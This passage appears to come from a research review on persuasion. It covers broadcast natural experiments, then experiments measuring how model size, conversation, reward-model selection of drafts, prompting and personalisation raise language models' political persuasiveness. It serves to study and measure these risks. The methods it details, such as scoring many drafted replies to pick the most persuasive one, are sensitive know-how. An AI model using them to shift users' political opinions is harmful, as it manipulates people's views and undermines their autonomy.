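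Martin and Yurukoglu then used a different source of chance variation, a channel's position in the cable line-up. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and that number depended largely on when the channel joined a crowded system. Where Fox had a better position, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of it a week, and the Republican vote among those drawn in this way was 0.3 percentage points higher. Satellite subscribers in the same areas see a national line-up, and their viewing didn't vary with Fox's local cable position, which suggests that local taste for Fox did not determine that position. The same method gave an imprecise estimate of zero for MSNBC, a more liberal channel. The Fox result is clear in comparisons between places in the same state. Comparisons within a county give a similar estimate, but its confidence interval includes zero.

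Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model of who watches, how viewing changes people's politics and how they then vote. In the model, removing Fox News from cable lowers the Republican vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect increases as Fox's audience grows and the channel moves to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the later effects were larger than he and Martin had expected.

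These are by far the largest estimates for an established democracy, and also the least direct, because they extend the effect of a few minutes' viewing to a channel's whole audience over several years. The model also assumes that a slanted channel never repels someone who watches it. The cable roll-out independently supports the estimate for 2000. The estimates for 2004 and 2008 depend much more on the model, because by then nearly every cable system carried Fox, leaving almost no systems without it for comparison.

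### Independent television in Russia

In the American studies, one slanted channel joined many others. In Russia in 1999, by contrast, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared the results of that December's parliamentary election in areas with and without the signal, after adjusting for other differences between them. Where people could receive NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

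Areas that received the signal may already have been more hostile to the government. Enikolopov and colleagues therefore also followed individual voters, and found that those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had intended to vote a month earlier. Some people may still have started watching NTV because they were turning against the government during that month. The signal comparison doesn't have this problem. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the channel changed votes.

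NTV may have changed so many votes partly because voters had little information about the government party, Unity, which was only a few months old. In the survey by Enikolopov and colleagues, 11% of respondents intended to vote for Unity and 28% later reported having done so, although the two questions had different numbers of answers. NTV also had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more on pensioners, who watched more television. Similarly, American political advertising works best on voters who know least about the candidates.

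The same result means that the government's party did about nine points better where NTV's signal didn't reach and the only national television channels available weren't independent of the government. That is a rough estimate of how much one new party gained in one election from having no rival on the air.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

From 1929, Germany's democratic Weimar government broadcast political news favourable to itself on the radio. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in radio reception to estimate how the broadcasts affected support for the Nazis. While the democratic government controlled the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the radio turned pro-Nazi, and by the election on 5 March the effect had reversed.

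Fixed traits of a town, such as wealth or religion, can't easily explain an effect that changes sign when control of the radio changes. But the Nazis also used the police and their own paramilitaries against opponents in those five weeks, and fear may have changed votes along with the broadcasts. After the election, radio helped the party recruit members. Once the dictatorship was in place, radio also increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews to the authorities.

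The broadcasts increased antisemitic acts most in places with a long history of antisemitism, and reduced them in places where antisemitism had historically been low. In Zaller's terms, the government could make sure that people received the message but not that they accepted it.

The most disputed case is Rwanda. In 1993 and 1994, the radio station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority, before and during the genocide in which Hutu militias and civilians killed several hundred thousand people. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the signal with villages where hills blocked it, measuring participation by later prosecutions. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. Broadcasts in one village also raised participation in neighbouring ones, and these spillovers accounted for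 more militia violence than direct exposure did.

The political scientist Scott Straus had argued against such claims in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and whether violence followed the broadcasts in time, and he interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide, and that its broadcasts mattered only in combination with the wider violence. An effect of 10% is partly consistent with this, since it leaves 90% of the violence to other causes. The estimate also has weaknesses. It is based on who could receive the signal, which isn't the same as who listened, and on prosecutions years later, which depended on who survived to testify as well as on who took part.

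### Changed minds, coordination and fear

A natural experiment can show that a broadcast changed what people did without showing why they did it. Someone who joined an attack after hearing RTLM may have come to believe the propaganda. Or they may already have hated their neighbours and learned from the radio that others would join in and nobody would punish them, or they may have feared what the militia would do to them if they stayed at home. The spillovers between villages fit coordination at least as well as persuasion, because the broadcasts couldn't have directly convinced people who hadn't heard them.

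The German evidence has the same ambiguity. A person might have joined the Nazi party in 1933 out of conviction or to keep a job, and a denunciation could settle a private quarrel. The Russian and American results are better evidence of persuasion than the results on party membership or violence because they measure votes cast by secret ballot, though some of the effect came through turnout.

A ceiling on how far argument can move opinion would not limit what a broadcaster achieves by telling people who already agree when and where to act, because coordination can change behaviour a lot while changing belief very little. But coordination needs people who are already willing, and the German towns where propaganda backfired suggest that a broadcaster can't count on finding them.

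The cases are also few and unusual. Researchers have studied Rwanda and Nazi Germany because people suspected that propaganda did great harm there, so these cases probably overstate what a typical state broadcaster achieves and are a poor basis for estimating a general persuasion rate for dictatorships.

### Repetition and control of the channel

A campaign contact lasts a few minutes, whereas Fox viewers could watch the channel every day for up to four years before the 2000 election. This may explain why broadcasting measurably changed votes when the average campaign contact changed none, but only if the effects of repeated exposure add up.

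Martin and Yurukoglu's model gives an idea of how they might. In it, someone who watches an hour of a news channel each week for a year moves about 5% of the distance between their own politics and the channel's. If nothing else influenced them, the share of the original distance covered after *n* years would be:

share covered = 1 − (1 / 1.052)^n

That comes to about 18% after four years and 40% after ten. The returns diminish, and the total approaches a limit at the channel's own position. This limit comes from the model rather than from evidence about viewers. It also moves with the channel, so a broadcaster that shifted its position gradually could draw its audience further.

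Direct tests of accumulation have been much less informative. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with articles and clips presented as coming from Fox, MSNBC or an entertainment source. Some effects lasted about a week. In one experiment, an MSNBC clip made viewers want the government to break up an average of 0.485 more technology companies. A week later the difference was 0.229. A Fox clip reduced the number by 0.307, but a week later the difference was only 0.113, which could be due to chance.

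Baum and colleagues gave some people two articles, a week apart, only in their experiment on marijuana legalisation. They found no reliable sign that two articles worked better than one, but the test was too weak to settle the question. No combination of two articles had more than 148 readers, and the interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, a range that includes backfiring, no added effect from the second article, and a fivefold increase. They calculated that an adequate test would need an unrealistic number of respondents because a single article has so little effect. In one earlier experiment, a second exposure had a further but smaller effect, and in another it added nothing.

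The effects of long exposure also don't necessarily wear off as people learn that a source is biased. DellaVigna and Kaplan expected that if Fox News swayed viewers only because they were slow to recognise its slant, the effect would disappear once they did. The effect was, if anything, larger in 2004 than in 2000, although a growing audience may explain that. Other evidence suggests that people do discount openly partisan sources. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that US newspapers that declared a party affiliation had no significant effect on the parties' vote shares between 1869 and 1928, and that endorsements moved voters mainly when a newspaper backed a candidate it would normally oppose.

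There is firmer evidence that competition reduces a broadcaster's influence. The Fox effect was smaller in towns whose cable systems carried more channels, and NTV had less effect on people who had other sources of political news. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that the three American cable news channels would have substantially more influence over elections under a single owner.

Viewers' freedom to choose what they watch also limits persuasion, and a monopoly removes that limit. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people prefer channels close to their own views, so a channel reaches fewer opponents as it becomes more extreme. Without that preference, people of every political leaning watched Fox, and the whole public shifted to the right over ten simulated years.

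## Experiments on model size and persuasiveness

Studies of campaigns and broadcasters compare people who received a message with people who didn't, while the persuader's skill stays roughly the same. Language models let researchers vary the persuader instead, because developers release models of the same design in several sizes. Researchers can then plot each model's persuasive effect against its size and see whether the curve levels off.

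A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. Pre-training sets these numbers by having the model predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Larger models generally predict better, and on many tasks performance rises with size so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. If persuasiveness rose as regularly, and steeply, a company could get a superhuman persuader just by paying for a big enough model. But some abilities improve only slowly with size, and others get worse before they improve, so researchers have to test models on people to learn how size affects persuasiveness.

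### One message each from 24 models

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 25,982 American adults. They reported it in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), and had also reported it earlier, in the preprint that gave the slope of 1.26 points.

Twenty-two of the 24 models had open weights, which anyone can download and retrain. They came from five families and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Models in the same family share a design and were trained mostly on the same text, so they differ mainly in size. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial systems whose developers don't disclose their sizes. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, a deliberately low estimate given unconfirmed reports of about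 1.7 trillion.

A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a text instead of following a request, so the researchers gave every open model the same further training on 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers. The examples were not aimed at persuasion. In a pilot with 2,325 people, a model trained this way was not significantly more or less persuasive than Meta's own version of the same model, which had gone through much more elaborate training.

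Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of 10 policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Three-quarters of the participants read one of these 720 messages, a twentieth read a message by a human writer, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about one position on a scale from 0 to 100.

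The analysis had two steps. The researchers first estimated each message's treatment effect. They then fitted a line relating those effects to the natural logarithm of the size of the model that wrote them. With the slope of 1.26, the gain is:

gain from a model *r* times as large = 1.26 × ln(*r*)

With a slope of 1.26, the gain is about 0.9 points for a model twice as large (1.26 × 0.69) and 2.9 points for one ten times as large (1.26 × 2.30). The 95% interval for the slope is 0.65 to 1.87, or 1.5 to 4.3 points per tenfold increase in size.

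These diminishing returns aren't negligible. The same formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, compared with a total effect of 5.77 points for the average-sized model. Hackenburg and colleagues stressed that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, but that comparison is weaker evidence than the slope. Based on how they assigned participants, only about 350 people read a message by any one of the 14 smallest models, so they could have missed even a fairly large gap.

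They also found that effects varied between messages with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, even after allowing for differences between models and issues. That is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in model size, so a persuader who could pick out the better messages would gain about as much as one who built a model ten times larger. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that messages on affirmative action persuaded few people whatever the model's size. Messages on veterans' health care persuaded many more, and larger models had a clearer advantage on that issue.

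### Why larger models did better

The case for a ceiling depended partly on why larger models persuade better. If they find stronger arguments, even larger models might find stronger ones still. If they only make fewer mistakes, the gains should end once the mistakes are gone.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and use of moral and emotional language. None of these features reliably predicted persuasion. The researchers also gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point for readable English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the side requested. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4's scores matched the human scores 96% of the time, and it was then used to score the full set.

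This score did predict persuasion. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When the researchers adjusted for the score, the relationship between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that size helped mainly by turning rambling or off-topic text into a competent short essay. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the top score, so a larger model could not improve on them in this way.

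This reading treats task completion as a mediator, a step through which size has its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues were careful about that claim, because neither model size nor task completion scores were randomly assigned and they looked for the pattern only after seeing the data. A model that stays on topic is probably also better at unmeasured skills, such as choosing arguments that matter to the reader. If so, adjusting for the score would also remove some of the benefit of those skills. The published abstract therefore calls task completion a "potential mediator", whereas the preprint's abstract said that it "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models.

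The score also sets a low bar, since a dull summary of the case for a policy and a brilliant speech for it would both get 3 out of 3. The best models all get full marks, which shows that they can do the basic task but not whether better writing would persuade more people.

### Where the 12-point ceiling came from

The published version keeps the preprint's ceiling of about 12 points, averaged across issues. Neither version's main text explains how the researchers arrived at this figure.

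The fitted line has no maximum, and it doesn't pick out 12 as a special value either. According to the paper, a model with 37.9 billion parameters has an effect of 5.77 points. Starting from there, the slope gives about 8.4 points at 300 billion parameters and reaches 12 only at around 5 trillion. (The line may lie somewhat higher than this. Centring a logarithm normally places the intercept at the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to a smaller model than the average size does.)

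The published version is more cautious in other ways. Its title omits "law" and adds "single-message". The preprint referred to an "imminent ceiling", while the published version raises the possibility of an "effective ceiling" on the gains from further increases in model size. Both versions describe the results as a possible lower bound on how persuasive a single message can be, because no model was specially trained to persuade.

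The journal article also adds evidence that the preprint lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the logarithmic line with four other curves that have diminishing returns. The best fit came from a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of size: it starts flat, rises and then levels off. Unlike the line, this curve has an asymptote. If it is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. A power law, which keeps climbing, gave as much as 5 points. The slope from the main analysis gives 2.9 points for the first step and 5.8 for both. (A power law would normally outrun a logarithm, but the researchers fitted these extra curves to individual answers, not to message effects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

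The S-shaped curve fit better than the logarithmic line by about 9 units on AIC, a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra adjustable terms. That is a substantial margin by the usual rules of thumb. On BIC, a similar measure with a heavier penalty, the margin was only 1.5. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the S-shaped curve and 1.47 for the line. They described the comparison as exploratory.

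The upper end of the curve also depends heavily on two models of unknown size. None of the open models had more than 72 billion parameters, so everything above that comes from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for these two instead of 300 billion, the levelling-off looked sharper, because the same effects were now attributed to much larger models. Their developers had also trained them in their own undisclosed ways. If that training made them less persuasive, the curve would bend even if size still helped. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this unlikely, since both models readily wrote persuasive political messages on request. Part of the S-curve's better fit may also come from the lower end, where tiny models write near-nonsense and their persuasive effect can hardly fall below zero.

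The evidence is therefore good for diminishing returns but weak for an asymptote. It applies only to a single short message from a model with no special training in persuasion and no information about the reader.

### The conversation study

People usually use chatbots through conversation, so the next step was to measure the effect of model size in that setting. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, held between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model by text and then rated the statement again. The model was told to move them towards a particular position, and the three experiments covered 707 positions in total.

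Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

To study size, the researchers used 17 models trained with very different amounts of computation. They gave most of the open models the same further training on 100,000 general conversations, so that differences between these models would mainly reflect size. The others were commercial systems such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, plus two open models, all with their developers' own post-training, which is the training after the main run that shapes how a model behaves. Most of the size comparison came from the first experiment, which used 10 issues on which the public initially held moderate views.

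Persuasion again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of size. Hackenburg and colleagues gave three slopes, each for a tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation in pre-training:

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with the same further training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

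The middle row is the best estimate of the effect of size alone because it holds later training constant. The bottom row doesn't establish that size has stopped mattering in commercial models, though it is often quoted as evidence of that. Its interval includes both zero and 1.83, and it covers only a few models, each with different post-training. In a direct comparison, the slope for these models was 1.39 points lower than for the uniformly trained ones, with an interval for the difference from −2.72 to −0.11, which only just excludes zero.

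The individual results show why the bottom row is so uncertain. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while Grok-3, which probably used about 12 times as much compute, moved it by only 9.1. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size as the later one, moved it by 8.6. Post-training evidently made a larger difference than a tenfold increase in size, and it can hide the effect of size when each developer does it differently. The sizes are uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied an outside estimate for the older GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders had said. If that figure is wrong by a factor of three, GPT-4.5 should be plotted about half a tenfold step larger or smaller, which corresponds to roughly 0.8 points on the overall line.

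The same experiments included a small check on the single-message finding. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also wrote static 200-word messages, which moved readers by 6.1 and 6.9 points. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5.5 times as much compute, which would add 1.2 points according to the overall slope. The observed gain of 0.8 is close, but the two models were tested in different experiments, so the comparison isn't exact. Neither model's messages came near 12 points, at least with British readers and British issues.

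### Parameters and compute

The slope of 2.9 points in the first study and the slope of 1.59 in the second are both gains "per tenfold increase", but they measure different increases. The first study counted parameters. The second counted what the researchers called effective compute, which they defined as the total number of calculations in pre-training. (Many researchers also adjust this figure for better algorithms, which let newer models learn more from the same amount of calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not.)

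The two measures come apart because developers can spend calculation on a larger model or on more text. Most of the figures listed for the open models follow a simple rule:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Three of the models show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Compute (10²¹ calculations) |
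|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 | 4 | 336 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 15 | 720 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 4 | 768 |

Llama3-8B has a quarter of the parameters of Qwen1.5-32B, but training it took almost as much compute because it was trained on nearly four times as much text. It also took more than twice as much compute to train as Qwen1.5-14B, even though it has fewer parameters.

Roughly converting compute to parameters brings the two studies' estimates closer together. Among the models with uniform further training in the first conversation experiment, the largest had 810 times as many parameters as the smallest and used about 5,000 times as much compute. Over that range, 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute is about 2.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters, well within the first study's interval of 1.5 to 4.3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that conversation could have greater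 returns to scale than static messages, but these slopes don't clearly show this. Conversation is more persuasive to begin with, and increasing model size then seems to add about as much as it does for a single message.

### Extending the curve

The researchers used the overall slope to estimate how persuasive larger models might be. They took 10.6 points as the effect of a current leading model. Ten times as much compute would add 1.59 points, for a total of about 12.2, and 100 times as much would add 3.19, for a total of about 13.8.

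The compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, the expected gain in persuasiveness is about 1.1 points a year (1.59 × 0.7).

| Slope | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | One year at fivefold growth |
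|---|---|---|---|
| All models (1.59) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Same further training (1.83) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Developers' own post-training (0.32) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The estimate of 1.1 points a year is more sensitive to the uncertainty in the slope than to the uncertainty in growth. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the annual growth rate, which implies 1.0 to 1.2 points a year. The interval around the overall slope implies 0.7 to 1.5 points a year.

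If persuasiveness follows a logarithmic curve, each extra unit of compute adds less than the last, but multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Compute grows by the same factor each year, so persuasiveness would rise at a steady pace for as long as that growth continued. Ten years of this would add about 11 points and double the effect of a leading model.

Those ten years would also multiply compute by almost ten million, which is implausible because of the cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. At the same price per calculation, ten times the compute would cost $5 billion and 100 times would cost $50 billion, for gains of 1.6 and 3.2 points. Cheaper chips would lower those prices, but cost would still limit how much a persuader could gain from model size alone.

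Growth could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Their length has been increasing about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for part of the fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027. If developers didn't compensate, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the yearly gain in persuasion from 1.1 points to 0.9. But they might well compensate by using more chips at once.

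### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

Opinion on a 0–100 scale can't rise above 100, so the persuasive effect can't keep growing forever. On an issue where the average person starts at 50, the largest possible average effect is 50 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a leading model is almost 25 tenfold increases away from that. The curve must flatten somewhere, but we can't infer from the scale whether it does so at 12 points or at 40. Hackenburg and colleagues also pointed to influential theories of communication which hold that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. Those theories may be right, but the scaling data don't locate such a limit, since they show a straight line over the range that the researchers tested.

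A more serious problem is that the largest models are no longer clearly the best. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier version of GPT, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ calculations to continue that pattern. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then made post-training much more productive. By a rough estimate, they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

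The figure of 1.1 points a year describes the largest training runs, which may not be the models people actually talk to. Epoch AI reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. On the overall slope, tripling compute would add less than 0.8 points over that whole period, while the largest runs, growing fivefold a year, would have gained about 2.8. Better post-training may well have made the best models more persuasive than this, but a curve based only on pre-training can't predict that. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again once developers had learned to scale up the new methods, and the next GPT to use more than GPT-4.5.

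The models in both studies are also old by now. The newest in the conversation study came out in early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven systems released around then or later that year, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its experiments compare developers rather than sizes, but one result is relevant to size. In August 2025, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The share of participants who supported this rose by 22.4 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 20.9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.0 with GPT-4.1 and 18.8 with Grok 4, each with a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points. Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, yet it was no more persuasive than the others and perhaps slightly less.

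Chen, Kalla and Le concluded that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the earlier trial by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, an older Claude chatbot raised support for its side by 20.3 percentage points on college fees and 12.5 on the minimum wage. The four newer models averaged 20.3 and 13.6 on the same questions. The two trials had different participants, so small differences between them mean little, but a large jump in persuasiveness should have been visible.

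Nobody appears to have published a scaling study that includes models from 2026. The newest experiments, such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compare AI systems with people instead of with smaller models. Repeating the older design would require a family of current models in several sizes with the same post-training. Developers have such models, but outside researchers can usually get only the finished products, which differ in both size and post-training.

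## Experiments on conversation, training and prompting

A developer can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The model can talk with people instead of sending them a text, and the developer can give it different training or instructions, or tell it about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tested all of these in the same experiments on British adults that produced the slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, a change that adds 3 points has almost as large an effect as a hundredfold increase in compute.

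### Conversation instead of a message

Static messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models moved it 2.94 and 3.60 points more. The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

A conversation takes longer than a short message, and the model writes more and can answer objections. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

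In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no such gain. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways. It wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs, argued directly over six turns, or held a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling method that uses questions to lead people to their own reasons to change. The effects averaged roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the direct conversation did no better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, so they should have detected a gain of 3.

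The two results may be compatible. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction and confirmed that GPT-4 made largely the same arguments in every condition. If conversation helps mainly by giving the model room for more arguments, their design would have removed most of the benefit. The motivational interview, which offered no new information, was usually the weakest method and had no detectable effect on immigration. But the studies used different models, issues and countries, any of which could explain the different results.

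### Training a model to persuade

The largest gain from post-training was 3.50 points, found in a direct comparison of the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had no part in training either version, and OpenAI's changes between the two are not public, so this result doesn't show which kind of post-training helped.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of their own. In one, supervised fine-tuning, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One possible reason is that some conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the model had little to learn from them.

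The other method, reward modelling, worked better:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, along with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a second copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the participant's opinion would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

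The persuading model itself learns nothing in this procedure. It only gets an editor. How much the editor can add depends on how well it predicts and how much the drafts differ. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain at one turn is roughly:

gain = accuracy of the predictions × spread of the drafts × *m*

Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and true effects. The value of *m* depends only on the number of drafts and is about 1.6 for 12 drafts, 1.9 for 20 and 3.2 for 1,000. Writing 1,000 drafts instead of 12 would therefore only double the gain, so better predictions or more varied drafts are more promising ways to improve the method.

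Reward modelling added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect, which was 7.3 points without it. It raised the effect of Llama3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made Llama3.1-8B at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used about 50 times as much compute. A persuader with little money can therefore get much of the persuasive effect of a leading model.

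The method did much less for models that already had their developers' post-training. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average was 0.63 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. They also considered their result a lower bound, because the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instructions.

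### Instructions to use information

Each conversation in the study used one of eight prompts, the instructions that a model receives before it starts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, point out that other people agreed, or begin by drawing out the participant's views, as in deep canvassing. The most effective prompt told the model to present many facts and a lot of evidence. Its effect was 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Deep canvassing and moral appeals were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

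Deep canvassing works when people do it door to door, so it may have failed here because an AI was doing it. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that people may see an AI as less empathic, and didn't conclude that these techniques are weak in general.

A much larger body of research suggests that choices like these make little difference. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies compared pairs of messages that differed in one of 30 ways, such as whether they told a story or used humour. The median difference in persuasiveness, expressed as a correlation, was 0.10. For 28 of the 30 choices, the plausible range of results for the next study (the prediction interval) included both gains and losses, so a technique that helps on average may still backfire in a particular case.

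The review conflicts with the AI experiments less than its title suggests. A correlation of 0.10 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 5 points, which is more than the information prompt gained. The review's averages may be too high, since studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Only two techniques had prediction intervals that excluded zero. One was giving more evidence, with a correlation of 0.225, and the other was a sales trick that briefly confuses listeners before making the request. O'Keefe and Hoeken stressed that they measured differences between messages, so a small difference doesn't mean that either message is weak.

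In a more direct challenge, Chen, Kalla and Le gave the same information prompt to newer models and found no overall benefit. The effects in the table below are percentage-point changes in the share of participants who took the chatbot's side, averaged over two American issues.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
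| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen, Kalla and Le concluded that the prompt helps Claude and Grok, hurts GPT and has mixed effects on Gemini. The harm to GPT is the best-supported finding, because it is large and appears in both experiments. In August, the gains for Claude and Grok were under one point, and each figure had a standard error of more than one point. The gains were larger in November, but the standard errors then ranged from about 2 to 5 points.

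They also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Urging the participant to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association with changes in opinion, and citing sources and numbers had none. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded, so the change in opinion may have led to the urging.

The prompt therefore did not reliably improve every model. Its average gain in the larger study is still well supported, because that study covered 707 positions and the benchmark covered only two issues. Newer models may use plenty of facts without being told to, in which case the instruction could displace other things they do well.

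### Information about the person

Many fears about AI persuasion concern microtargeting, or fitting the argument to the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it to the prompt. Later, they trained models on conversations that included those details and nine others, such as age, party and political knowledge, and trained the reward model to use the same information when choosing replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

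Those figures measure only the value of having a participant's profile in advance. Even without one, a model in conversation can respond to whatever the participant types, so some tailoring happened in every condition. The result from Argyle and colleagues avoids this problem because their tailored message was a single text, and it was also no more persuasive than the generic one. One explanation for both results is that most people respond to the same arguments in roughly the same way, which would leave little to gain from tailoring.

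Other research is more favourable to personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls it decisive, citing an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal information succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. The two figures are probably the same result, since raising even odds by 81.2% gives a probability of 64.4%. The comparison varies both the persuader and the access to personal information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

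### Information density

To explain why some conditions worked better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many fact-checkable claims the model made in each conversation, which they called information density. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

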